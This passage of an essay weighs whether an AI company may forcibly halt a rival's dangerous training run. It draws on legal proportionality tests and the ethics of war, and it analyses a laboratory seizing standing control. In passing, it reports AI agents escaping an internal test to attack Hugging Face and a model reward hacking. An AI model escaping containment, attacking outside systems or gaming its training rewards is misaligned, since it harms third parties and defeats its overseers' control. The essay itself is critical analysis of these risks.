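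Ten experienced judges divided evenly over the same law and the same evidence. But balancing sometimes decides a case. The Israeli court also ruled against part of the security fence in the West Bank that had passed the tests of suitability and necessity, because it cut farmers off from their land for too little gain in security. Canadian courts rarely rule against a measure on balancing alone. Department of Justice Canada counts only one case, *R v K.R.J.* in 2016, in which a measure passed every other stage and failed at balancing, although Barak reads an older ruling on dentists' advertisements the same way.

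In the citizenship case, Barak's side compared the measure with the next-best alternative, not with doing nothing. That reasoning would make the site shutdown harder to justify. The gain to weigh against a few weeks of lost computing would be only the *extra* safety the shutdown provides over, say, alerting the government of the country where the data center stands. A company would naturally count the survival of everyone on Earth as the gain. The extra safety might be enormous, or it might be close to nothing if the government would have acted in time.

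If the company may count the whole catastrophe, balancing hardly restrains it and gives it little incentive to keep its act small. Suppose it puts the chance that the run kills everyone at one in 100,000. With eight billion people alive, that is 80,000 expected deaths, far more than enough to outweigh a pause at one site. At one in 1,000, the figure is eight million, which might well outweigh the worldwide shutdown too.

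Möller gives a reason to resist such sums. A state may not kill a randomly chosen person to save five others with the victim's organs, even though this would save more lives. He distinguishes *interest balancing*, which weighs costs against benefits, from *balancing as reasoning*, which means making a moral argument that takes everything relevant into account, including what sacrifice anyone can legitimately demand of a person for other people's benefit. Temporarily losing the use of some chips is a far smaller sacrifice than dying, so balancing as reasoning also supports the site shutdown, but it at least leaves room to ask who is entitled to demand that sacrifice.

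### Whether balancing dissolves rights

Tsakyrakis thinks courts should not be balancing at all. In 2009 he called proportionality an assault on human rights, and he has since defended and extended that charge. He argues that the test turns every human interest into a provisional right, then trades these rights off against one another and against other goods. Freedom of religion thus loses its special standing and becomes one more interest to weigh. In his view, judges end up asking how intense or far-reaching the interference is, as if all values could be measured in a common unit, instead of asking whether the state has wronged somebody.

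Möller replies that this describes bad applications of the test. One of Tsakyrakis's examples is the Strasbourg court's decision to weigh freedom of expression against the feelings of Austrian Catholics who objected to a blasphemous film. Tsakyrakis would give those feelings no weight. Möller agrees that the court probably went wrong, but points out that it could have excluded the objection when it asked whether banning the film had a legitimate aim. He also denies that balancing needs to be morally neutral, since deciding how much a right matters is already a moral judgment.

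Matthias Klatt and Moritz Meister defended proportionality in the same journal in 2012, drawing on the legal theorist Robert Alexy. They argued that the scale only organizes an argument. A judge who classes an interference as light or serious must give reasons, including moral ones, and may give some rights more weight from the start. Alexy has answered Tsakyrakis in a similar way. Tsakyrakis responds that the moral reasoning still becomes part of a measurement, and that nobody has explained what is being measured.

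The defenders seem right that balancing can include moral argument. But the more "balancing" means thinking carefully about everything relevant, the less it helps a judge or a company decide what to do.

Neither side of the debate over balancing gives the company authority. On Tsakyrakis's view, a safety rule for computing would not raise a human rights issue, because only restrictions that deny a person's dignity do, and nobody has a human right to run a data center as they please. Ronald Dworkin, whose idea of rights as "trumps" inspired much of the criticism of balancing, accepted limits on rights to prevent a catastrophe, as de Hert notes. But Tsakyrakis and Dworkin were discussing what a political community may do to its own members, and a company that disables a competitor's chips is not acting for one.

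### The test without a legal basis

The company's defender could reply that the need for a legal basis is only a legal requirement, since nobody needs legislation to authorise rescuing a drowning child. If proportionality is a moral standard, perhaps the company can skip the legal basis and begin with the aim. Möller's version of the test seems to support this reply. Its four stages run from legitimate goal to balancing and don't mention a legal basis, and he insists that proportionality is a moral concept.

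However, requiring a legal basis lets people know the rules in advance and plan their lives around them. It also settles who may interfere with people's lives. A moral version of the test doesn't need a statute, but whoever acts must still be entitled to do so.

Möller's four stages do not determine who may carry out the shutdown. The goal, the effectiveness of the shutdown, the lack of a milder alternative and the burden on the developer could all be the same whether a court, a rival laboratory, a foreign army or a private individual acting out of boredom disabled the chips. If passing the four stages were enough, all of them would be permitted to do so. Reductivists about the ethics of war accept something close to this, as long as the agent is capable and has suitable motives. Anyone who finds it hard to believe needs a further condition about the agent. Möller had little reason to state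 one, because his examples are state policies, and he takes states' general right to make policy for granted.

A better reply would be that the company's lack of authority also counts against the act, but that a great enough danger could outweigh it, much as Lazar argues for unauthorized wars. But anyone who gives this reply must give up the claim that a small act needs no grant of authority.

### What human rights standards ask of companies

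The test was designed for public bodies. The Convention binds states, and the Canadian Charter applies only where there is enough government action. A developer whose chips stopped working would normally sue the company under ordinary law, and could bring a Convention claim only against a state, perhaps for failing to protect the developer. The company could therefore correctly say that it had not violated the Convention, but it could not then cite the Convention's test as approval of what it did.

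Courts have occasionally judged private citizens by proportionality, including the hunter in Jena and a motorist in a Hamburg case of the same year. The motorist wrongly believed that an oncoming driver was misusing his headlights and drove into his path to make him stop. But Stone Sweet and Mathews explain that both cases depended on a provision of the criminal procedure code that authorized citizens to detain fleeing suspects. The courts were deciding whether the two men had stayed within a power that the law gave to everyone. AI companies have no comparable power over one another's training runs.

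The United Nations has a separate standard for business, the Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which its Human Rights Council endorsed in 2011. Under these principles, states have a duty to protect people from abuses by others, including companies. Companies have a responsibility to respect human rights, which means avoiding infringements and dealing with any harm they are involved in. A company should look for possible harm before it acts, consult the people it may affect, and help repair the damage it causes. The principles are not legally binding, but many governments and large companies have accepted them as the basic standard of conduct.

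By this standard, a developer that knowingly carried out a training run that might kill people would be failing badly. The company that stopped it would also fall short if, as is likely, it had not consulted the developer or the other customers at the site. Its aim of saving lives would not excuse this because, according to the official commentary, supporting human rights in one area does not offset a failure to respect them elsewhere. Under the commentary, companies must also respect rights whether or not states do their part, but a state's failure to protect people does not give a company the state's role.

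Under the principles, a company has more responsibility if it has a business relationship with the wrongdoer. It should use its leverage to change the other party's conduct, and consider ending the relationship if that fails. A cloud provider that rented chips to the developer could therefore suspend the service if its contract allowed. It would only be withholding something of its own, whereas a rival laboratory usually has nothing to withhold from the developer.

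## What counts as the least restrictive means

The natural defense of a site shutdown is that nothing milder would have stopped the run in time. Courts have heard defenses like this since the Prussian police cases, but they disagree about how well a milder measure must work before it rules out a harsher one. Whether the defense succeeds also depends on which alternatives are considered and who chooses them.

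### The strict reading

Alexy, in *Constitutional Rights and Proportionality*, derives the necessity test from his theory of rights. He treats constitutional rights as principles that the state must realize as far as the facts and competing principles allow. If two measures serve a goal equally well and one intrudes less on a right, choosing the harsher one hurts somebody and helps nobody. In symbols, let *e*(*m*) be the effectiveness of a measure *m* and *i*(*m*) its intrusion. Then *m* fails the test if there is a feasible alternative *n* with

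*e*(*n*) ≥ *e*(*m*) and *i*(*n*) < *i*(*m*).

Alexy's example is a German ban on puffed-rice Easter rabbits and Santa Clauses, which shoppers might mistake for chocolate. The Federal Constitutional Court thought a label would protect shoppers just as well, so the ban was unnecessary.

Barak (2012), in *Necessity*, quotes an Israeli ruling that the legislature must start on the lowest "step" and climb only until it achieves its purpose. The test is less demanding than it sounds because Barak counts very few measures as alternatives. Bilchitz (2014), in *Necessity and proportionality*, quotes him as requiring an alternative to match the challenged measure's "intensity and efficiency" and differ only in burdening the right less. A milder measure that costs the state more money doesn't qualify, and judges consider it only at the balancing stage.

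Bilchitz thinks the strict reading can be too hard on governments and also too easy. It is too hard because a judge can nearly always imagine a slightly milder measure. Germany required health warnings on cigarette packets, for example, but it could have made manufacturers pay for an advertising campaign instead. The test also becomes too easy to pass, because a milder measure hardly ever works exactly as well. Barak cites the puffed-rice case as a correct use of the test, but a ban surely prevents more mistakes than a label that some shoppers won't read, so the ban should have survived by his own standard. Alexy avoids this problem by asking only that the two measures be "broadly speaking, equally suitable", which already loosens the test.

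### The moderate reading

Bilchitz prefers a test that Canada's Supreme Court used in the 2009 *Hutterian Brethren* case. Under this test, judges consider whether a less drastic measure would achieve the goal "in a real and substantial manner", even if not quite as well. He would have them list the feasible alternatives, drop those that would not meet that standard, estimate how much each of the others intrudes, and then decide whether a gain in liberty is worth a loss of effectiveness.

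The West Bank fence failed only the balancing test in the Israeli court. It passed the necessity test because the court accepted the army's view that another route would give less security. Bilchitz would have rejected the fence under the necessity test, because the other route gave nearly as much security and did far less harm.

The same disagreement affects a company choosing how to stop a training run. In the table below, effectiveness is the percent chance that the run stops in time, and intrusion is a score out of 100 for how much the measure takes from everyone it affects. All the numbers are invented.

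| Measure | Effectiveness | Intrusion | Strict reading | Moderate reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worldwide shutdown | 95 | 90 | Passes | Fails |
| Disabling one site's chips for good | 90 | 60 | Fails | Fails |
| Site shutdown | 90 | 25 | Passes | Fails |
| Government order to suspend the run | 85 | 10 | Passes | Passes |
| Publishing the evidence | 30 | 2 | Passes | Too weak to count |

The strict reading rules out only the permanent disabling, since the temporary worldwide shutdown works equally well and intrudes less. The company may choose the worldwide shutdown because no other remaining option reaches 95 for effectiveness. On the moderate reading, the site shutdown is preferable to the worldwide one because it is five points less effective but 65 points less intrusive. The government order is preferable to the site shutdown because it is another five points less effective but 15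 points less intrusive. The strict reading therefore permits even the most intrusive act on the list if that act works slightly better than the rest.

The effectiveness scores are guesses about an event that has never happened, and nobody could reliably tell a 90 from an 85. This weakens an objection a company might make, that no loss of effectiveness is small when everyone's life is at stake. Bilchitz also quotes Alexy's rule that the more serious an interference with a right, the more certain its factual premises must be. This resembles the scaling premise, since a larger act needs better evidence. But the company could gather evidence by itself, so the rule doesn't show that a larger act needs more authority.

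The result also depends on how the aim is worded. A broad aim can make standing control look necessary, as Lerche warned, but a very narrow one can leave only one possible measure. If the company's aim is "to make this run physically impossible by Thursday", only disabling the chips will achieve it. If the aim is "to keep this run from causing a catastrophe", other measures could also achieve it.

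### What belongs on the company's list

Bilchitz would include every alternative that is practically feasible, but he warns that governments can use expense or controversy as an excuse to leave options out. In *S v Williams*, a 1995 case about whipping juvenile offenders, South Africa's government argued that it lacked the staff and facilities for other sentences. The Constitutional Court considered the alternatives itself, including community service and correctional supervision, and said that resources should be made available for them. By the same standard, a company can't rule out pausing its own work because it would lose revenue, or going to the government because officials are slow, although slowness is a stronger reason if the danger is two days away.

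A company is most clearly within its rights when it pauses its own work. Laboratories have done this on a small scale. Axios reported that OpenAI paused model training after a security breach in July 2026. Perez (2026) notes in *The Law of Stop* that Anthropic rolled back part of a model's training in February after finding reward hacking, in which a model earns high scores without doing the intended task. But a company that pauses alone does not stop its rival's training run. At most, the pause takes some pressure off the rival and makes a request to stop more credible.

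Warning the developer, or publishing the evidence if it won't listen, may be more effective than it seems, because the developer may not know what its system is doing and might stop at once if told. In the July breach, about 1,200 AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) found a way to communicate during an internal test at OpenAI and reached the open internet. Some 700 of them attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Hugging Face stopped the intrusion without knowing where it came from, and OpenAI took four days to trace it to its own agents. A developer that already knows what its system is doing, and disagrees about the danger, would be harder to persuade.

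One US order undermines any general claim that officials can't move fast enough. On June 12, 2026, three days after Anthropic released Fable 5, the Commerce Department ordered it to suspend foreign nationals' access to that model and to Mythos 5, a version of the same model with some safeguards lifted. Perez cites a report that the company had 90 minutes to comply. Anthropic couldn't sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both versions from everyone. The episode is a poor model of procedure, because the government improvised with an export-control measure and had not published its legal basis. The order also concerned access to finished models, and a training run might be harder to restrict this way.

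A court could hear both sides before any work stopped, and judges can often grant urgent temporary orders. But the company would need a legal claim against the developer, and its fear of the developer's training run does not obviously give it one. Public authorities or people directly threatened by the run might be better placed to bring the case.

### The 2026 calls for a slower pace

An agreement among developers would restrict only those who accept it, so it intrudes less than any halting act. Such an agreement briefly looked achievable in September 2026. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argued that capabilities were advancing too fast for safety work to keep up. He cited AI's growing role in building the next generation of AI and the Hugging Face breach, which had convinced him that a more capable swarm of agents with similar faults could do catastrophic damage. He feared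 that within six to twelve months such a swarm might be able to take over the entire internet.

He proposed three steps:

1. Each leading company gives outside evaluators lasting access, much like an employee's. Anthropic committed to this at once.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government support where the law requires it.
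3. Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones.

Amodei was clear that pacing does not mean halting training. The heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind endorsed the essay the same day, according to Perez. *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (Huamani and Chan, 2026) describes Amodei's ranking of possible international agreements by difficulty. A ban on a few plainly dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons, would be easiest. Testing before release would be harder, a "speed limit" on AI that improves itself harder still, and a full pause hardest.

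Commercial and political pressures stood in the way. The laboratories were competing for customers, and Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public. Open Magazine's *AI’s Brake War* (2026) reported that President Trump replied with "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" American developers still worried about China. Sandra Wachter of the Oxford Internet Institute told Huamani and Chan that the necessary cooperation between countries was "highly unrealistic".

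Antitrust law, which forbids competitors from colluding, was a more specific obstacle. Felstead (2026) explained the problem in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, before Amodei's essay appeared. A company that pauses alone makes no agreement, so it runs little risk. But an agreement among rivals to stop developing products looks like a restriction of output, which American courts ordinarily condemn without hearing any justification. Even if a court did hear one, it might not accept safety as a justification. The Supreme Court once rejected engineers' argument that competitive bidding would endanger the public, because antitrust law is based on the assumption that competition is good.

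Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett earlier described four versions of such a scheme in *Coordinated Pausing*. In the mildest, each developer pauses voluntarily under public pressure if its model shows dangerous capabilities. In the others, developers agree to pause together, sign up with a common auditor whose tests trigger the pause, or pause because the law requires it. Felstead observes that commitments, verification and penalties make a pause effective but also help prove that an illegal agreement exists. A statute requiring developers to stop at set thresholds would largely solve this problem, because complying with a statute is not an illegal agreement.

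Critics objected to letting the companies write the rules. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian laboratory Cohere, said a technology this important should not have rules "written by a small group of commercially aligned companies". Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, pointed out that Amodei's company was winning the race he wanted to slow. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, called the industry's request for an antitrust exemption "a ruse". A shutdown imposed on one company would raise these complaints much more sharply than an agreement that rivals join willingly.

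Some of the plan has gone ahead. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) reported in November that outside evaluators had started work at Anthropic. He also proposed legislation that would include speed limits on self-improving AI, and repeated that stopping or pausing AI development altogether was neither feasible nor desirable.

Slow measures like these are poor alternatives to a site shutdown if the danger is days away. They are much more viable alternatives to standing control, which is meant to govern AI for years. A larger act may therefore be harder to call necessary, because a problem that lasts for years leaves time to try other solutions.

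### Who already has a power to stop AI

The company could also ask a body that already has the legal power to intervene. Perez, a law professor at Bar-Ilan University, looked for such powers in forty instruments that govern AI, including statutes, international principles, technical standards and companies' own policies. Only seven contained a binding provision about stopping, whether a power for public authorities to order a halt, a duty on private parties to carry one out, or a requirement to build in the capacity to halt.

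| Instrument | Who may or must act | What stops |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | The system's user or human overseer; market authorities and the European Commission | The system in use; its availability on the market |
| Korea's Framework Act on Intelligent Informatization | Whoever a central government agency tells to activate an emergency shutdown | The running system |
| Korea's Framework Act on AI | The science minister, after finding a breach | The violation, which may mean the service |
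| Vietnam's Law on AI | Developers, providers and state agencies | The system, by suspension or recall |
| China's 2023 measures on generative AI | Providers and regulators | Unlawful output; the service |
| China's 2026 measures on human-like AI | Providers and regulators | The service |
| California's AI Transparency Act | The provider and its licensee | The licensee's use |

Only three of these laws provide for stopping a system while it is running. In the EU, only private parties hold that power. The Commission can require a company to restrict a general-purpose model or withdraw it from the market, with fines of up to three percent of worldwide turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. Companies promise to delay *development* mainly in voluntary frameworks, which let each company judge whether it has reached its own threshold.

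None of the forty instruments covers the chips, the servers or the power supply. Export controls govern who can acquire chips, not what owners do with them afterwards. So the site shutdown would act on a part of the system that no public body has an AI-specific power to switch off. In the United States, the AI Kill Switch Act, introduced in the House in July 2026, would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a developer to shut a system down after a defined incident, but the bill does not cover chips. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have required developers to be able to stop a training run.

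How much this gap helps the company depends on where the data center is. In Korea, the head of any central agency may require a developer to activate an emergency shutdown to prevent imminent harm to people's lives, and the developer must comply unless it has good cause not to. Perez doubts this would work well in a real emergency, because the power is spread across the government with no institution to run it. Even so, a company that disabled a Korean data center without first asking an agency to use this power would struggle to argue that it had no alternative. That argument would be more plausible in the United States, though the June episode shows that officials may find another source of authority.

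Perez wants legislatures to fill the gap by authorizing emergency orders to the companies that control computing infrastructure. Each order would identify the activity to stop, limit disruption to other users, give reasons and expire soon unless renewed. Those affected could get a prompt review. Such an order would be close to the site shutdown in size and duration. The main differences are that a public agency would decide under a law and that somebody could challenge the decision.

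### Comparing means does not license the agent

If the company checks every alternative and finds that none would work, it has shown that its shutdown is the mildest effective measure. But the necessity test, like Möller's four stages, doesn't determine who may act. Barak states it as a rule for legislators, who already have the power to choose among the measures being compared.

The fence case treated authority and proportionality as separate questions. According to the abstract published with the Supreme Court of Israel's *Beit Sourik Village Council v. Government of Israel* (2004), the villagers first argued that the military commander had no authority to seize their land. The court looked to the Hague Regulations and the Fourth Geneva Convention, which let an occupying commander take land for military needs. It then asked whether the route was proportionate. Necessity affected the commander's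 authority, since he could seize land only where military needs required it, but the power came from the law of occupation. A private security firm with the same security concerns and the same proposed route would not have had that power.

A license based on necessity alone could also set companies against each other. Two laboratories might each believe that the other's training run is about to end in disaster, and find that disabling the other's chips is the mildest measure that would work. The license would then permit both to do so.

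A defender could reasonably reply that how restrictive a measure is depends partly on who imposes it. It is worse for a developer to have a rival switch off its chips than to receive an order from a regulator that must hear its objections and can be sued. The invented scores above partly reflect this. But this only gives the company a reason to prefer an authorized agent when one exists. When none exists, counting the missing hearing as an extra burden still doesn't explain why this company, rather than anyone else who might act, may impose that burden.

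### Why the company's own list will be short

*Judgment of the High Court of Justice in Beit Sourik*, published by the Israeli human rights group B'Tselem, records that the Council for Peace and Security, another Israeli organization, joined the villagers' case and proposed an alternative route for the fence that would harm them much less. The court gave more weight to the army's judgment about security than to the Council's, but still ruled against about thirty of the forty kilometers in dispute. Without the Council's proposal, the judges would have had little to compare the army's route with.

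Bilchitz generalizes from such cases that both sides should propose alternatives and that the court should give reasons for rejecting any of them as unfeasible. A company acting alone would have no opposing side to propose alternatives. It knows its own tools well, but it may not know that the developer has already planned a safety review for next week, that the data center's owner would suspend the run if asked, or that a local agency has emergency powers. It may also be slow to think of measures that would cost it money, such as pausing its own work.

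The burden of proof matters for the same reason. Some Israeli judges have asked whoever challenges a law to identify a specific, clearly milder alternative. South Africa's Constitutional Court put the burden on the state when it struck down the death penalty, partly because the state had not proved that life imprisonment would fail to serve the same purposes. If the burden fell on the developer, one that learned of the shutdown only when its chips stopped would have had no chance to propose an alternative beforehand, and the company couldn't have asked for one without revealing a plan that depended on surprise. If the company had the burden instead, it would have to show that a warning would have failed, which is hard to do without having given one.

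## Proportionality and necessity in the ethics of war

Philosophers of war use the same two requirements as the courts, but developed them for cases in which people may die whatever anyone does, so their versions suit a company that says it is preventing extinction. In *Proportionate Defense*, McMahan explains that necessity compares a defensive act with other ways of averting the same harm, while proportionality compares it with doing nothing. If killing were the only way to stop someone from viciously pinching you, it would be necessary but disproportionate, and you would have to put up with the pinch. Likewise, if a shutdown is necessary but disproportionate, the company has to let the training run go ahead.

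### Who is liable and who is a bystander

McMahan also divides proportionality according to who suffers the harm. *Narrow proportionality* applies to people who are liable to defensive harm, and an act violates it by harming them beyond what they are liable to. Some people have been liable to death, for example, but nobody has ever been liable to years of continuous torture. *Wide proportionality* applies to people who are not liable. Harming them is permissible only if it prevents a substantially greater harm.

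In 1984, for example, Bernard Goetz shot four panhandlers in a New York subway car. McMahan thinks the shooting was disproportionate in the narrow sense, because the men posed little threat, if any, and in the wide sense, because the shots endangered other passengers trapped in the car. An act that is disproportionate in the wide sense is always wrong, but one that is disproportionate only in the narrow sense may be permissible if the excess harm to the liable person is the lesser evil.

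In the site shutdown, the people most likely to be liable are the executives who keep the run going after a credible warning. McMahan, in *Necessity and Proportionality in Morality and Law*, bases liability on moral responsibility for a threat of wrongful harm, and thinks greater responsibility makes a person liable to more harm. An engineer who sincerely believed the run was safe would be less responsible than the executives, and an investor who knew nothing about it would be hardly responsible at all. The site's other customers, such as a hospital whose booking system runs there, are bystanders. Losing two weeks of computing is a small harm to impose on executives who are threatening everyone on Earth, so narrow proportionality is unlikely to rule out the shutdown.

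Liability is less certain when the danger is only a probability. McMahan holds that someone whose attempted murder is sure to fail is not liable to defensive harm, however wicked the attempt, because harming that person protects nobody. Other philosophers disagree. If a run has a 1 percent chance of killing everyone, then by McMahan's reasoning its executives would not be liable in the 99 cases out of 100 where it would kill no one. The company can't tell beforehand which case it is in, so it would do better to treat the executives like the hospital and defend the whole shutdown as the lesser evil.

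That defense is easier here than in most wars. On McMahan's account, the harm prevented need not exceed the harm done by as much when the people harmed are also the people protected. The hospital's patients would die with everyone else if the run went wrong, so they are beneficiaries as well as bystanders, though the company might still owe them compensation. But the same reasoning makes standing control easier to defend, because although it restricts far more people who have threatened nobody, they are all beneficiaries too.

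### Which goods and harms count

In *Proportionality in the Morality of War*, the philosopher Thomas Hurka argues that only the goods in a war's just causes, such as repelling an invasion, count in its favor. Economic gains cannot justify killing, so he does not count the end of the 1930s depression in favor of World War II. He places no such limit on harms, so damage to the economy or to scientific research counts against a war. By the same reasoning, a company deciding whether to halt a rival's AI development could count the lives it expected to save, but not the market share it would gain. It would also have to count as a harm the loss of any medicines that the rival's model might have helped discover.

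The company would also have to consider how others might respond. The Soviet invasion of Czechoslovakia in 1968 gave NATO a just cause for war, but Hurka observes that most people think a military defense would have been horribly wrong because it risked a global nuclear war. He leaves open how far another party's wrongdoing reduces one's own responsibility for what follows, but finds it very hard to accept that such wrongdoing always removes that responsibility. If a government answered a halting act with missiles, the company would have to count the casualties in its calculation.

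Lazar's entry on war in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that the benefits used to justify starting a war cannot include averting threats that will arise only if the war starts. Similarly, if rivals sped up their work because they feared a shutdown, the company could not justify its act as protection from that extra danger.

### Necessity as a trade-off

In *Necessity in Self-Defense and War*, Lazar (2012) rejects the strict reading of necessity for self-defense because it would let a defender shoot to kill for a 90 percent chance of stopping an attacker, even if disarming her and breaking a rib offered an 85 percent chance.

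Lazar instead compares the options in pairs. A more harmful option is necessary only if the extra risk it averts justifies the extra risk it inflicts, judged on the evidence a reasonable person in the defender's position would have. He weights the harms morally, so an injury to a bystander counts for more than the same injury to an attacker. An option that inflicts 15 units of harm and averts 14 is unnecessary if another inflicts 10 and averts 10, because the five extra units inflicted avert only four.

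McMahan, in *The Limits of Self-Defense*, came to a similar view independently. In one of his cases, ten murderers are about to kill 100 people. A rescuer can kill all ten, with a 99 percent chance of saving the 100, or kill one in a way that is certain to save them but also kills two innocent bystanders. McMahan thinks the rescuer must choose the first option, because the second saves only one more of the 100 on average and kills the two bystanders.

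McMahan compares two options by taking the less harmful one as the default and considering what harm it would leave unprevented. The more harmful option is necessary only if its extra harm is proportionate to that unprevented harm. If a victim can escape an attempted murder with a bruise, killing the attacker is unnecessary because the only further harm it would prevent is the bruise, which does not justify killing.

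Necessity then becomes a second proportionality test. Hurka (2008), in *Proportionality and Necessity*, likewise derives necessity conditions from proportionality conditions because the former are "comparative versions of them". A company that has overestimated the danger therefore can't rely on the necessity test to correct the mistake, since both tests use the same estimate.

### An invented calculation

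To apply these methods to a claimed danger of extinction, suppose a project has a 1 percent chance of killing all 8 billion people alive, which comes to 80 million expected deaths. Standing control removes nine tenths of the risk, while the site shutdown removes a tenth, since the developer can start again once the chips are back on.

| | Risk that remains | Expected deaths that remain | Expected lives saved |
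|---|---|---|---|
| Doing nothing | 1% | 80 million | 0 |
| Site shutdown | 0.9% | 72 million | 8 million |
| Standing control | 0.1% | 8 million | 72 million |

Suppose the site shutdown does as much harm as ten deaths, by interrupting services like the hospital's, and standing control does as much harm as 100,000 deaths, mainly by slowing medical research. Suppose also that "substantially greater" means ten times as large. To be proportionate, the site shutdown has to save 100 lives on average and standing control has to save a million, and both easily do.

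The necessity test doesn't support the smaller act either. By McMahan's method, the company starts with the site shutdown as the default, which leaves 72 million expected deaths. Standing control would prevent 64 million of those while causing additional harm equivalent to about 100,000 deaths, so it is the better option. In the earlier comparison, a government order to suspend one run was preferable to a site shutdown because it was milder and worked nearly as well, but here the milder measure is the site shutdown, which would leave nine tenths of the danger in place.

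Lazar gives a reason to expect gaps like this. Killing one enemy soldier usually does little to stop the enemy state, and stopping one training run may do equally little to halt AI development as a whole.

On Lazar's account, both acts satisfy necessity, so the company may choose either the more effective one or the more restrained one. McMahan's account may be stricter, because he suspects that a third party with a duty to defend someone is not permitted to choose the less protective option when both burden the defender equally. A company that believed it had a duty to protect humanity might therefore do wrong by shutting down only one site, even though that is the more restrained act.

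### Very small and speculative probabilities

The result depends heavily on the 1 percent. If *p* is the chance that the project kills everyone, the site shutdown saves 800 million × *p* lives on average. It must save at least 100 to be proportionate, so *p* must be at least one in 8 million. Standing control saves a further 6.4 billion × *p* lives, but it must save about a million more to justify its extra harm, so it beats the site shutdown only if *p* is at least about one in 6,400. The tests therefore permit the site shutdown while ruling out standing control only if *p* is between those two figures.

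But nobody can measure such a probability, and averaging experts' guesses favors the most alarmed. Suppose half of a company's advisers put the chance of disaster at 10 percent and the other half at one in a million. The average is about 5 percent, and it would still be about 5 percent if the skeptics had said one in a trillion.

In *Preventive War and the Killing of the Innocent*, McMahan considers how to weigh speculative threats. The threatened harm has to be discounted by its probability, which normally makes it hard to show that a preventive war is proportionate. When 8 billion lives are at stake, only an enormous discount would change whether an act is proportionate.

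McMahan's *Paralysis Case* shows how much evidence might justify striking first. You have an illness that will soon paralyze you for a time, and an old enemy tells you he will kill you while you are helpless. You overhear him confirm the plan and find the details in his diary, but the police think you are delusional, and only one hospital can keep you alive. McMahan thinks it seems justified to kill him first. A company whose warnings officials have ignored has weaker evidence than you do in this case, though it might feel it is in the same position. It is relying on a disputed forecast about a developer who intends no harm, whereas you have read your enemy's own plan.

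A minimum standard of evidence would exclude flimsy claims, but a single standard would exclude the site shutdown along with standing control. The standard has to rise with the size of the act to keep acts small, as under Alexy's rule that more serious interferences need more certain factual premises. Lazar's account has a similar effect, because doubt about whether the threat is real or the target is liable gives more weight to the harm the defender inflicts and less to the harm averted.

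Suppose doubt raises the required margin in the example from ten to 1,000. Standing control is then justified over the site shutdown only if the probability of the danger is at least about 1 in 64. At 1 percent, standing control fails and the site shutdown still passes. This is the strongest support for the view that the tests restrain a company. But a margin of 1,000 is very demanding, and standing control would still meet it if the company put the probability at 10 percent.

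### Rights that limit adding up

Many people think some harms are too trivial to add up. Hurka thinks that threats to more people can justify more force, but only up to a point. In his view, a large enough group might be allowed to break someone's arm to save themselves from being tickled, but even a million people may not kill the tickler.

Limits on adding up trivial benefits protect one person from a grave harm that would give many others a trivial benefit. In the invented example, the grave harm is death, which the company wants to prevent. Most of the people under standing control would lose some freedom to use or make chips, which is far less serious than dying, so these limits do not help them.

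The objection has more force when the probability is tiny. If the danger is one in 8 million, the site shutdown improves each person's chance of surviving by one in 80 million. Perhaps a benefit that small is as irrelevant as avoiding a tickle, however many people share it. But if the disaster happened, each victim would lose a whole life. The answer depends on whether we should judge the shutdown by each person's risk beforehand or by the loss if the disaster happens.

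Another objection is that standing control restricts innocent people as a means, whereas the hospital's loss in the site shutdown is a side effect. McMahan counts this difference among the factors that affect wide proportionality. In his encyclopedia entry, Lazar also treats intended killing as worse than unintended killing, other things equal, but denies that the difference is absolute. If it isn't absolute for killing, it is unlikely to be absolute for restrictions on computing. Giving intended harm more weight would raise the figure of 100,000, but that figure would have to rise more than sixtyfold before standing control lost its advantage at the tenfold margin.

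### The harms of standing control

That figure left out what may be the worst harm, the loss of self-government. Hurka argues that a nation may kill to defend its independence even if the invader would not harm citizens who surrendered. Although nobody may kill to protect one person's vote, an invasion takes political rights from many people for many years, comes with a threat to kill anyone who resists, and intrudes on a country its citizens regard as a kind of home.

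Standing control would affect billions of people indefinitely. The company would not replace their governments, so the loss would be smaller than in a conquest. It could still be very large if societies came to depend on AI for most of their important work.

There is no agreed way to convert lost self-government into deaths, but we can calculate how bad the loss would have to be to outweigh the deaths prevented. Spread over 8 billion people, 64 million expected deaths amount to an extra 0.8 percent risk of death for each person. Because the people restricted are also the people protected, this comparison assumes that the benefit need only exceed the harm, without the tenfold margin. Standing control is then better than the site shutdown only if living under it is less bad than an extra 0.8 percent risk of dying. People would disagree about whether to accept that risk to keep their political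 freedom. If the danger were 50 percent, the extra risk would be 40 percent, and far fewer people would accept it.

Standing control could also cause a catastrophe. Christiano thought existing states would be right to see a laboratory with overwhelming force as a threat to their existence. If the laboratory's bid for control brought a 6.4 percent chance of a war that killed a billion people, the expected deaths would cancel standing control's whole advantage over the site shutdown. As with Czechoslovakia, the prospect of very many deaths can be a reason against using force as well as for it.

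The comparison changes again if governments could remove much of the risk by law, say eight tenths of it. Control by the company would then save only 8 million more lives on average, or one person in every thousand, and the loss of self-government could more easily outweigh that. The site shutdown might give governments time to act, and it would let outsiders examine the run before anyone took a larger step. These are good reasons to start with the shutdown, unless the danger would become impossible to stop in the meantime.

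### Limits that do not depend on weighing

The target's past conduct may limit an act more reliably than any calculation. Hurka distinguishes causes that are sufficient to justify war, such as resisting an invasion, from causes that only add to the case once a sufficient one exists, such as disarming a state that might attack later. On this view, Israel was wrong to bomb Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, but the coalition that fought Iraq in 1991 could legitimately disarm it because Iraq had invaded Kuwait. Similarly, a court may adjust a criminal's sentence to protect the public, but it may not imprison someone who has committed no crime.

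McMahan accepts that preventive war could be just in rare cases. But he objects that its defenders concentrate on the would-be attacker's fears and leave out what the other side must have done to become liable to attack. Even conspiracy laws, which punish people before they cause harm, require them to have done something wrong.

A developer that continues a run after a credible warning has arguably done something wrong, but most of the people under standing control have not, and some have not yet started a company or bought a chip. This supports a moral distinction between a site shutdown and standing control. It may not fully justify the shutdown, though, because if the danger lies in how the developer might later use the finished model, the shutdown resembles a preventive strike like the Osirak raid.

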